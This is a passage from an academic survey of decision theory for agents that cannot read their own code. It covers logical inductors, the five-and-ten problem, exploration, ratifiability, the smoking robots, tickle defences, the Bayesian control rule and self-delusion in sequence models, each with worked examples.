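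All these results hold only in the limit. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense, and the market would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. No program can calculate how long to wait, either. If a program could calculate the day by which any given provable statement's price must have passed 99 cents, and likewise for every higher price below $1, it could be used to test whether any statement is provable, and no such general test exists. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this among the gaps in the theory, which gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

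The results also assume that the algorithm runs as specified. A statement about Pₙ refers to the prices that the market's program would produce when run correctly, even if a damaged chip makes the machine produce different ones. A machine with such damage could therefore have accurate beliefs about a program it no longer runs.

### The five-and-ten problem

A logical inductor forms beliefs but does not choose actions. The obvious way to build a decision procedure on it is to estimate the expected utility conditional on each action and take the action with the highest estimate. This is evidential decision theory using the inductor's probabilities.

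Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tries this procedure on what looks like the easiest possible decision. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent chooses between 5 units and 10 units. Its utility is the number of units divided by 10, so taking 5 gives 0.5 and taking 10 gives 1. With A for the action and U for the utility, the agent follows this rule:

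take 5 if E(U | A = 5) > E(U | A = 10); otherwise take 10

Garrabrant shows that the agent may keep taking 5 forever instead of learning to take 10, even though it faces the problem every day. This can happen if one trader in a logical inductor starts with most of the money and bets that taking 5 yields 0.5, which is true, and that taking 10 yields about 0, which is false. The other traders have too little money to move the prices much, so the agent compares 0.5 with about 0 and takes 5.

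The trader loses nothing on the false bet. Suppose that "the agent takes 10" trades at 4 cents and "the agent takes 10 and gets utility 1" trades at 1 cent, so the conditional probability of utility 1 given that the agent takes 10 is 25%. To push that probability down, the trader sells four shares in the second statement and spends the 4 cents on one share in the first. If the agent took 10 and got utility 1, the trader would owe $4, collect $1 and lose $3. But the agent takes 5, so all the shares are worthless, and the trader breaks even and can repeat the bet. Traders that bet the other way gain nothing for the same reason, so they never grow rich enough to correct the price.

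Eve took both boxes because she was certain that she would, but Garrabrant's agent doesn't need to start out certain about its own choice. A false belief about what 10 pays is enough, because it leads the agent to make choices that never test the belief.

The example proves only that a logical inductor can behave this way, and most might not. Sam Eisenstat, commenting on Garrabrant's post, defended the use of such worst cases by arguing that the market's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely. Eisenstat also pointed out that this particular problem can be fixed by making the inductor obey the basic rules of logic and give probability 1 to anything already proved, since the agent can easily prove that taking 10 gives utility 1. This fix doesn't help an agent that has to learn from experience what its actions lead to.

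Another commenter suggested giving traders enough new money before each decision to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that the rich trader would still lose nothing, because its false bet loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 some of the time, and expecting that it might isn't enough.

### Exploration and its costs

Exploration makes the agent take every action occasionally. Garrabrant's version puts two rules ahead of the comparison of utilities, using a small number ε:

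- If the probability of taking 5 is below ε, take 5.
- If the probability of taking 10 is below ε, take 10.

Consider the agent that is stuck on 5. Under the new rules, "I will take 10" is true whenever its price is below ε, so it behaves like the self-contradicting statements above. Its price settles near ε, and the agent takes 10 about that often, on days that no efficient trader can foresee. The bets on 10 now pay out, and the rich trader loses money until the price is right. In the long run the agent takes 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. (Agents that reason by proof have a similar device, the chicken rule.)

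An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day with ε = 0.001 takes each unattractive action about ten times a day, and just one of them could be disastrous. Lowering ε makes these actions rarer but also slows learning.

Garrabrant considers a second problem more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it judged the action best or because the exploration rule applied, and the consequences may differ, especially when somebody is predicting the agent. Suppose it repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. Both begin by cooperating and get 2 points each. Occasionally the agent explores defection. The opponent can't predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns that defecting earns more and does it more often. The opponent learns to predict defection and defects too,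 and both end up with 1. If the agent then explores cooperation, it gets 0, so it has no reason to return to cooperating.

Garrabrant's main example of this failure changes the utility in the five-and-ten problem to

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

where P(A = 5) is the agent's own probability that it will take 5. The agent gains a little by taking 10 and far more by being an agent that expects to take 5. If exploration keeps this probability between 0.01 and 0.99, the utilities at the two extremes are:

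| | Agent usually takes 5 | Agent usually takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 today | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Takes 10 today | 0.109 | 0.011 |

The agent would do best to stay in the left column, where it gets about 0.104 a day. But each day P(A = 5) is a fixed number that the agent can look up, and it is the same whether or not the agent is about to explore. The agent therefore learns by comparing payoffs within a column, where taking 10 always yields 0.005 more than taking 5. It learns to take 10, moves to the right column and gets about 0.011 a day.

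This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. Eells's argument for taking both boxes fits this case closely, because the agent has good access to its own probabilities and the prediction is one of them.

If a stronger predictor could foresee the explorations, exploring 5 would yield about 0.105 and exploring 10 only 0.010, which would give the agent evidence in favour of 5. Exploration therefore works when the predictor is very good but fails when the predictor is only as good as the agent.

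*An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post on the same difficulty, considers having an early, crude stage of the inductor decide whether to explore, so that the decision is available to a predictor in time. But the decision is then available to the later stages too. If it rules out exploration, they again assign the unattractive actions a probability of practically zero, and the agent can't condition on those actions. The post proposes a test environment in which an agent can infer from an observation whether it is about to explore. An agent that ignores the observation does fairly well, but loses any other information the observation contains.

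Readers of the post disagreed about whether exploration belongs in a theory of rational choice. One called it a hack, arguing that an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that this uncertainty should be enough. Another replied that nearly all good methods for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds rely on exploration. The answer was that a gambler explores to get information for later rounds, which is different from exploring so that a conditional probability is defined. Garrabrant's agent faces its problem again every day, so information is useful to it. But by exploring 10, it learns what 10 is worth when unforeseen, and it uses that value to decide whether to take 10 habitually.

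### Ratifiable policies

Many learning programs never assign probabilities to their own actions. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't need access to its code or a forecast of its behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) investigated what happens to such learners when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions.

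Self-driving cars might face this situation. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful style looks better because it has fewer accidents. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than the trial suggested.

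Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever selects has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's value estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to, and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If another action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually give that action a higher estimate and move away from the policy.

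In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the probability q with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability q. The full box is worth 10 and the other box 5. Taking one box then has an expected reward of 10q, and taking both has 10q + 5. Both boxes are better by 5 whatever q is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. But the policy as a whole earns

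q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

which is highest when q = 1. A learner that settles down therefore gets 5 when it could have had 10. The cause is the same as in Garrabrant's example, since the predictor responds to the agent's general tendency and not to what it does on the day. If the predictor instead foresaw each particular act with some fixed accuracy, the learner would find more full boxes on the days it took one, and ordinary learning would work.

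In Death in Damascus, with a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, apart from rare exploration, can't settle on any policy here because it never mixes evenly. Bell and colleagues simulated a different learner, which favours actions with higher estimates more and more strongly over time. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5, it reliably learned to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as this preference strengthened slowly enough. They also constructed a problem in which such a learner almost surely never settles on a policy, even though a ratifiable one exists.

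Without exploration, the theorem becomes much weaker, requiring only that the actions the policy does select be equally good. Any policy that always selects the same action meets this requirement, including always taking one box. A learner that happened to start with one box and never tried anything else could therefore keep its 10. Exploration stops the agent in the five-and-ten problem from always taking the five, but it can also lead this learner to give up one-boxing.

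The agent might avoid this problem by learning the value of whole policies, so that it compares 5 with 10 instead of 10q with 10q + 5. Bell and colleagues consider this sound in principle but don't know how practical it is. There are far more policies than actions, and the agent has to follow each policy long enough for others to respond to it.

### Agents that test promises

Both failures involve estimates of what reward an action would have earned on days when the agent did something else. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rational learning without these estimates. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the theory assigns rewards only to the options the agent takes.

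The agent considers a collection of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent makes its choice and also states its own estimate of the reward. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

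In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take 10 and get 1" is correct every time it is tested, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that the agent must estimate its reward as 1, and since it may not overestimate, it must actually get 1 on average, which requires taking 10 almost always. A false claim that taking 10 yields nothing, like the rich trader's, cannot do harm here, because a hypothesis gains influence by predicting a higher reward than its rivals do.

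Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent as an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose "take 5 and get 0.5" bids 0.5, while "take 10 and get 1" has only 0.6 to bid. The second hypothesis wins, pays 0.6, receives 1 and can bid the full reward it promises from then on. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited sum. A poor hypothesis can therefore always save enough for another chance, which the honest traders in Garrabrant's market could not do.

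The same reasoning applies when an option pays only if the agent doesn't take it. Suppose the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that foresaw its own choice would always prefer the other option, much like the contrary agent D. The learning agent gets 0 every time it takes the second option, so it settles on the first. It doesn't consider what the second option would have paid on the days it took the first.

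In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box as long as the box is full whenever it does so, including in rounds when it is only testing a hypothesis. In Garrabrant's modified problem, this condition fails because the predictor can't foresee the tests. The agent can then be sure of a reward of 0.005 for taking 5 and 0.010 for taking 10, so the theorem guarantees only 0.010, about a tenth of what was available.

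Another popular standard for learners is to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent got and what it could have got from the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard using a variant of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. Always taking option 1 earns 3/4, with a regret of 1/4. Always taking option 2 earns 1/4, with no regret. Minimising regret would therefore lead the agent to the lowest possible reward. Meeting the regret standard in general also requires random choices that the environment can't predict, and Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on being able to make such choices.

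The agent does not need probabilities for its own actions or a description of its code. In fact, none of its hypotheses can be a complete model of it. If one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice and estimate in every round, another could use the result to promise a reward of 1 for an action the agent was not going to take. The agent would have to test this second hypothesis but never could, because testing it means taking the action it recommends. This is the diagonal argument again, and the agent avoids the contradiction by using slightly more computing time than any of its hypotheses.

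The agent needs accurate records of which hypothesis it followed, what reward that hypothesis promised and what reward followed. If a fault credited rewards to the wrong hypothesis, the agent would misjudge its hypotheses without noticing. Testing is also still a form of exploration. The agent will test a hypothesis that recommends reckless actions if it promises a reward of 1. The theory assumes that the agent survives these tests, that each round is judged on its own reward and that there is always another round.

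## What an agent may infer about itself from its own actions

An agent that cannot read its own code can still learn about itself from its actions, as someone who keeps skipping the gym learns that they dislike it. Problems arise when the agent makes this inference before acting and decides whether to take an action based partly on what it would reveal.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. An agent is handed a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but infected people pet kittens more often than others do. Let s be the hidden fact of whether the agent has the parasite, and a its action. A CDT agent weighs the outcomes by P(s), which is the same for both actions, so it pets the kitten. An EDT agent uses P(s | a) and leaves the kitten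 alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection. Older versions of the problem involve a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski objects that the original smoking lesion problem contradicts itself. If everyone followed evidential decision theory (EDT), nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion. Demski therefore built a version in which the correlation between smoking and the lesion remains.

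### The smoking robots

A factory makes two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not.

| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover doesn't smoke | −100 | 0 |
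| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot doesn't smoke | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this but cannot read their own code. Each has one part that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The deciding part uses the robot's real values to calculate what each action is worth. The part that holds beliefs has no access to those values or to the calculation, so it can infer the robot's type only from the robot's actions.

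An EDT smoke-lover compares these two quantities:

- smoking: 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes)
- not smoking: −100 × P(smoke-lover | doesn't smoke)

It prefers to smoke only if smoking raises the probability that it is a smoke-lover by less than 0.1.

Suppose all the robots explore by smoking at random with a small probability ε, and those that aren't smoke-lovers never smoke for any other reason. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at the rate ε, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would choose to smoke more. If they all smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would stop unless almost every robot was one. They settle at a rate in between, k times ε, where smoking and not smoking are equally good.

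Let n be the share of robots that are smoke-lovers. Hardly any robot smokes, so a robot that doesn't smoke has a probability of about n of being a smoke-lover. The two options are equally good when

kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

which gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

With n = ½, k is 1.5. If there are 1,000 robots of each type and the exploration rate is 1%, 15 smoke-lovers and 10 other robots smoke. So 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of non-smokers. This difference of about ten percentage points lowers expected utility by about 10 units, which cancels the pleasure of smoking.

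The formula holds for n below 0.9. Above that, a robot is already so likely to be a smoke-lover that smoking can't raise that probability by ten percentage points. Smoke-lovers also smoke much more often, about 53% of the time when n is 0.95.

A CDT smoke-lover puts its chance of destruction at n whether or not it smokes, so it expects 10 more from smoking and smokes. The hunter destroys it anyway, and it ends with −90. The hunter also destroys the EDT smoke-lovers, who nearly always end with −100 because they avoid smoking, which would be evidence that they will be destroyed.

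Demski thinks choosing a policy in advance, as in UDT, would not help, because there is no earlier point at which the robot knew less in a way that would help it choose. Demski admits the robots are badly designed, but considers them a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

### The same robots with reversed payoffs

One commenter replied that the same design can be used against CDT. In this version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 units of pleasure from smoking but later loses 100 to illness, unless the hunter destroys the robot first. The other robots lose 100 by smoking in every case.

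| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover doesn't smoke | 0 | 0 |

If half the robots are smoke-lovers, a CDT smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and declines. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, the hunter will destroy it, and smoking is worth about +10. It smokes and gets the 10, because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover.

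The commenter argues that both calculations mix the robot's real values with its beliefs about those values. The figure of −90 is what a smoke-lover would suffer if the hunter spared it, which never happens. The CDT robot gives this outcome a weight of one half because it believes it might be the other type, yet it keeps a smoke-lover's values throughout. The EDT robot in the original problem also mixes the two, using a smoke-lover's pleasure in smoking to decide whether to act like a robot that takes no pleasure in it.

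A consistent calculation would pair each type's fate with that type's values:

value of a = P(smoke-lover | a) × (what a smoke-lover gets from a) + P(other | a) × (what another robot gets from a)

Robots of both types then do the same calculation and act alike, so a robot's type can't be inferred from its action. This is consistent, but it makes some robots act against their own preferences. With half the robots of each type, the original payoffs give −45.5 for smoking and −50 for not smoking, so every robot smokes, including those that dislike it. With the reversed payoffs, smoking is worth −45 and no robot smokes, so the smoke-lovers miss the 10 they would get from smoking. The calculation is consistent because it leaves out what the robot wants, even though the deciding part of the robot knows this.

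Another commenter defended CDT by giving the reversed payoffs a different story. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but gives evil people lifelong itching, and nobody knows for certain which type they are. If most people are evil, it seems sensible even for a good person to leave the sword alone. The commenter conceded that a real person might notice a warm feeling when imagining the heroic deeds and infer that they are good. But that feeling is extra information of a kind the robots don't have.

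The story makes CDT's answer look reasonable but doesn't show that the EDT agent is mistaken. Evil people gain nothing from the sword, so those who choose to pick it up are good. An agent that knows this can rely on it.

Demski proposed a rule meant to get both versions right. It compares each action with its alternative while holding fixed what the action would reveal. Under the original payoffs, smoking scores +10 and declining −10, so a smoke-lover smokes. Under the reversed payoffs, smoking still scores +10, but declining scores at least 40, because a robot that declines is probably the other type, and by a smoke-lover's values that type has avoided a loss of 90. The rule therefore wrongly tells a smoke-lover to decline, as Demski accepted when the first commenter pointed it out.

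### The tickle defence

A simpler remedy is to let the robots find out what they want. Suppose that smoke-lovers feel a craving and other robots don't. A robot that notices its craving knows that it is a smoke-lover before it acts, so it learns nothing more about its type by smoking. Both theories then give the right answer in both versions. Under the original payoffs, an EDT robot compares −90 with −100 and smokes. Under the reversed payoffs, a CDT robot values smoking at +10 and also smokes.

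The tickle defence of EDT appeals to a tickle, which is any inner sign (such as a craving) that reveals the hidden cause of an action. Knowing the cause removes the correlation between the action and the cause's other effects. Agents do not always feel a craving, so Eells proposed a more general sign, the metatickle, which is the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. He used it to argue that EDT agents with this knowledge take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

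Knowing what it has thought also keeps an agent from making some less plausible inferences. A third commenter on Demski's post imagined an agent considering a mission with even odds of gaining 100 or losing 1,000. The agent could first give up 10 to run a calculation that would move the probability of success to either 1% or 99%. The commenter worried that an EDT agent would skip the calculation and go, reasoning that an agent that goes must have calculated that the mission was safe. Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation. Similarly, happy dogs wag their tails, but an EDT agent doesn't expect to make a dog happy by wagging its tail for it. The commenter later agreed that the example rested on a confusion.

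Lewis objected that some agents lack this self-knowledge and still need a theory of choice. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) replies that a comparison of two theories should use the best version of each, even if some agents can't meet its requirements. He also cites Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs without at least unconscious access to them. Demski's robots are a good reply to Stalnaker's point as it applies to values. They can act on their values because the part that decides has access to them, even though the part that forms beliefs does not.

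Brian Skyrms raised a different problem, which affects even agents that introspect well. He modelled deliberation as a gradual process with two rules:

- The agent becomes more confident that it will take whichever action currently looks better.
- The more certain it is of its choice, the less its action tells it about the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, let the gap be the probability that box B is full given that the agent takes only box B, minus the probability that it is full given that the agent takes both. An EDT agent prefers taking only box B when the gap exceeds 0.001, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. An undecided agent sees a large gap and moves towards taking one box. As it grows more certain that it will take one box, the gap shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two actions look equally good and deliberation stops, with the agent nearly but not completely sure that it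 will take one box. Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up doing so.

Huttegger keeps the first rule and changes the second. In his model, the gap shrinks because the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes, however certain it is of its choice. The agent may begin by moving towards one box, as before. But it keeps learning when the two actions look equally good, so the gap falls below 0.001 and taking both boxes looks better. From almost any starting point, the agent ends up certain that it will take both.

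Huttegger has a good argument against stopping where Skyrms's agent does. At that point the agent's action still carries information about the prediction, so further thought might uncover something relevant, and even slight progress would be enough to favor one option. But the new rule assumes much of what Eells needed to show, because it stipulates that self-examination removes the link between action and prediction. Huttegger accepts that it won't always. In his terms, agents act with "integrity" when their choices depend only on their beliefs, their values and a decision rule that they endorse. If hidden factors also influence the choice, the link may remain and the agent may take one box.

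Hidden factors are normal for an agent that cannot read its code. Imperfect introspection can still help, because it only has to make the gap small enough. The gap has to fall below a tenth of a percentage point in Newcomb's problem, but only below ten percentage points for Demski's smoke-lovers, so a vague craving might be enough for them.

Frank Ramsey went further and held that an agent's present choice can never be evidence about the past for that agent, although it can be for other people and for the agent later on. Huttegger applies his claim only to agents that act with integrity. This narrower claim seems safer, because an agent with hidden motives has no obvious reason to ignore its choices as evidence about those motives.

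### Egan's psychopath button

Andy Egan published a case in 2007 in which ignoring what a choice reveals about the agent looks like a mistake. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he is almost certainly not a psychopath, but he also thinks only a psychopath would press the button.

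Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at +10, his own death at −100, and the status quo at 0. He gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, which would rise to 90% if he pressed the button. If he follows CDT, he values pressing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, and presses. If he follows EDT, he values it at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, and doesn't. Egan thought it irrational to press. *Egan and Agents* reports that in informal polls, philosophers with no training in decision theory mostly agreed with him.

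The same paper contrasts Paul with Coco, a chocolate lover from an example by Huw Price. A bodily state that precedes migraines makes people crave chocolate, but the chocolate itself does no harm. An EDT agent in his position gives up chocolate to avoid evidence of a coming migraine, which seems foolish. The paper's test is to suppose the hidden fact is settled one way, then the other, and see whether the EDT choice still makes sense. Coco is better off eating the chocolate whether or not a migraine is coming, so the EDT comparison misleads him. He should give the migraine the same probability whether he eats the chocolate or not.

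Paul's case is different because the hidden fact determines what the button will do to him. If he is a psychopath, pressing kills him, and if not, it gives him what he wants. Any evidence that pressing provides about whether he is a psychopath is therefore also evidence about what pressing will do.

The test also distinguishes the two versions of the smoking robots problem. Under the original payoffs, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking whether or not the hunter is coming, so evidence about its type should not affect its choice. Under the reversed payoffs, smoking brings pleasure or illness depending on whether the hunter is coming, so the evidence should affect the choice. People who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem will not accept the test as a general rule, because it implies that they should take both.

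Some causal theorists reply that Paul has stopped thinking too early. According to Huttegger, James Joyce holds that an agent should choose only when maximally informed, and Paul's own inclinations are information. Suppose Paul is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and certainly not one if he doesn't. As he becomes more inclined to press, his probability of being a psychopath rises. When he is about 10% likely to press, that probability reaches 9%, and pressing is no better than refraining. Further deliberation leaves him there, like the traveller in Death in Damascus. This outcome is better than pressing without hesitation, but it doesn't support Egan's verdict that pressing is wrong.

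### The Bayesian control rule

In these examples, before the agent takes an action, it considers what the action would reveal about itself. An agent that learns as it goes has to decide what to conclude from its past actions, and a simple mistake in doing so can cause serious errors.

Suppose that a delivery robot is in one of two buildings, east or west, with equal probability. Its designers have written a policy for each. At every junction, the east policy turns left 90% of the time and the west policy 10% of the time. The robot doesn't know which policy it should use, so it picks one by tossing a coin, and turns left. If it now treats the turn as evidence, its probability of being in the east building becomes

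(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The robot has seen nothing of the building, and its new confidence comes entirely from a coin flip. Because it now favours the east policy, it will probably turn left again, which would compound the error by raising the probability to almost 0.99. If it learned only from its own turns, it would eventually become certain of one building and be wrong half the time.

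Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, compare an agent's own actions to imaginary data that a statistician generates from her model. She would never add those data to her real observations, because they only reflect what she already believed. But if she sends them to the source she is studying, she can learn from its response.

Their solution, the Bayesian control rule, treats the agent's past actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes, so its value is no longer evidence about them. The agent repeats these steps:

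1. It picks one of its hypotheses at random, with a probability equal to its current confidence in that hypothesis.
2. It takes an action from the policy that goes with the hypothesis.
3. It observes the result and updates on the result alone.

Write m for a hypothesis, a for the action and o for what the agent then observes. The new probability of m is proportional to

P(m) × P(o | m, a)

Ordinary conditioning would include another factor, P(a | m), the probability of the action under the hypothesis. Suppose a left turn leads to a lift 70% of the time in the east building and 30% of the time in the west, and the robot finds a lift. Under the control rule, the probability that it is in the east building is 0.7. If the robot also counted the turn as evidence, the probability would be about 0.95.

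*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) proves that an agent following the rule converges on the right policy, given a finite set of hypotheses and two conditions. First, evidence must accumulate steadily enough, without large swings between one run and another. Second, hypotheses that make the same predictions wherever the right policy leads must also recommend the same policy. Without the second condition, the robot might never settle on a policy. If the two buildings looked the same along every route that either policy used, the robot would have no evidence of which policy was right.

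Another test of the control rule used simulated slot machines with ten levers, each paying out at a different unknown rate. A standard method that usually pulls the lever that looks best and occasionally explores got stuck, pulling the best lever only about 60% of the time. The control rule earned less at the start but eventually did as well as a method that computes its strategy beforehand and needs far more computation.

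Older control methods mostly ignore the distinction between actions and observations, yet they work well. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, explains that if an agent has no doubt about its policy, every hypothesis gives its actions the same probability, so the extra factor P(a | m) cancels out. Standard methods avoid the problem because they compute the best policy before following it. The problem arises only when the agent is still working out how to act while it acts.

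### Self-delusion in sequence models

The same error appeared in programs that learn by imitation. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or an expert's next move, and can then act by producing the items it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model used this way can wrongly treat its own output as evidence.

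Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the expert opens box 1, that proves the prize is in box 1. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, whichever box it picked, although the chance is one half.

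A second example uses a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that conditions on its own actions raises its probability that a lever is the best from 0.2 to 0.6 just by pulling it once. Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 pulls for this model. In one, it pulled a bad lever 19 times although the lever paid only 5 times, and in another it settled on a different bad lever. In three runs that treated past actions as interventions, the model tried more levers early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end. These six short runs only illustrate the pattern, which the change in probability from a single pull explains.

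A language model can wrongly treat its own guess as evidence. People who write "cheeseburgers are on the menu" have usually seen the menu, so a model that writes this as a guess may continue as if someone informed had written it. If later models are trained on such text, the training reinforces the original guesses.

Ortega and colleagues propose to correct this during training. The model acts, and the expert then shows what they would have done in the same position. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but the sequence continues from the model's own action. The model therefore encounters many situations in which its earlier actions were uninformed, and learns not to rely on them. The method needs an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes, because recordings of the expert don't show what would have followed a different action.

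Self-delusion is not always serious. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) varied how predictable the expert and the environment were. Imitation failed when the expert was consistent and the environment noisy, because the model then got most of its information from past actions. When the environment revealed the hidden fact, the model's own actions made little difference. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) adds that a model can first learn the structure of a task from recordings, which takes a lot of data, and then lose the delusion with relatively little further training on the correct behaviour. On that account, self-delusion is mainly a problem for models trained only on other people's actions, rather than a permanent defect of sequence models.

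### When an action is evidence about its source

Whether an agent can learn about itself from its own actions depends on how those actions came about. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot learn from its actions, only from their effects. That is correct for the delivery robot, which knows that it chose its policy by flipping a coin. But Self-AIXI, described earlier, correctly learns about itself from its actions.

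Suppose an engineer installed either the east or the west policy in the robot, and the robot cannot read which one it has. The robot then finds that it has turned left.

| How the policy was picked | Probability of the east policy | Probability of the east building |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer knew the building and installed the matching policy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The engineer tossed a coin | 0.9 | 0.5 |
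| The robot tossed a coin | Already known | 0.5 |

When the engineer knew the building, the robot's turn reflects that knowledge, so the robot can learn about both its program and its surroundings. When the engineer tossed a coin, the turn is evidence about the program only. When the robot tossed the coin itself, it knows which policy it drew and has nothing to infer. An action can be evidence about a hidden fact only if that fact made the action more or less likely, and only to the extent that the agent doesn't already know what it could infer from the action.

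The control rule therefore requires some self-knowledge of its own, since the agent must know how it produced its actions. An agent that cannot inspect its code may be wrong about this. Suppose the robot believes that it draws a fresh policy at each junction, but allows a 20% chance that the mechanism is stuck, equally likely on either policy, and that it keeps no record of its draws. Before the robot moves, the probability that it is stuck on the east policy is 0.1. After one left turn, the probability is

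(0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.18

The turn is evidence about a fault, though it still gives no evidence about the building. A robot that treated every past action as an intervention would miss this evidence and could keep turning left indefinitely without suspecting a fault. An agent can also make the opposite error. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent refuses a good action because it concludes that taking it would prove its own reasoning unsound.

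## When an action would show that the agent is malfunctioning

A damaged agent may act differently from a healthy one, so an action can be evidence of damage. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly choose a poor option, and will take the best one only if it is hit by cosmic rays, which can change the contents of a computer's memory. If an EDT agent supposes that it takes the best option, it must also suppose that rays have hit it. It would then pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the best option looks bad, even though taking it wouldn't cause any damage.

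### The cosmic-ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a version of this problem with dollar amounts. An agent can take $100 or $1. With a tiny probability p, a cosmic ray makes it take the amount it didn't choose. If the agent learns that this happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a check-up.

Suppose an EDT agent is sure that it will choose $1. It would take $100 only if a ray hit it, so it values taking $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It values taking $1 at $1, so it takes the $1. An agent that is sure it will choose $100 values taking $1 at $1 − $1,000 = −$999, so it takes the $100. Both agents' beliefs turn out to be correct, but the second agent ends up with $99 more.

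The post *Decisions are not about changing the world* compares what the agent attempts to take, instead of what it ends up with:

| | No ray | Ray | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to take $100 | 100 | 1 − 1,000 | 100 − 1,099p |
| Attempt to take $1 | 1 | 100 − 1,000 | 1 − 901p |

Attempting to take $100 is better whenever p is below one half. A CDT agent also chooses $100, because it assigns the same probability to damage whichever amount it takes.

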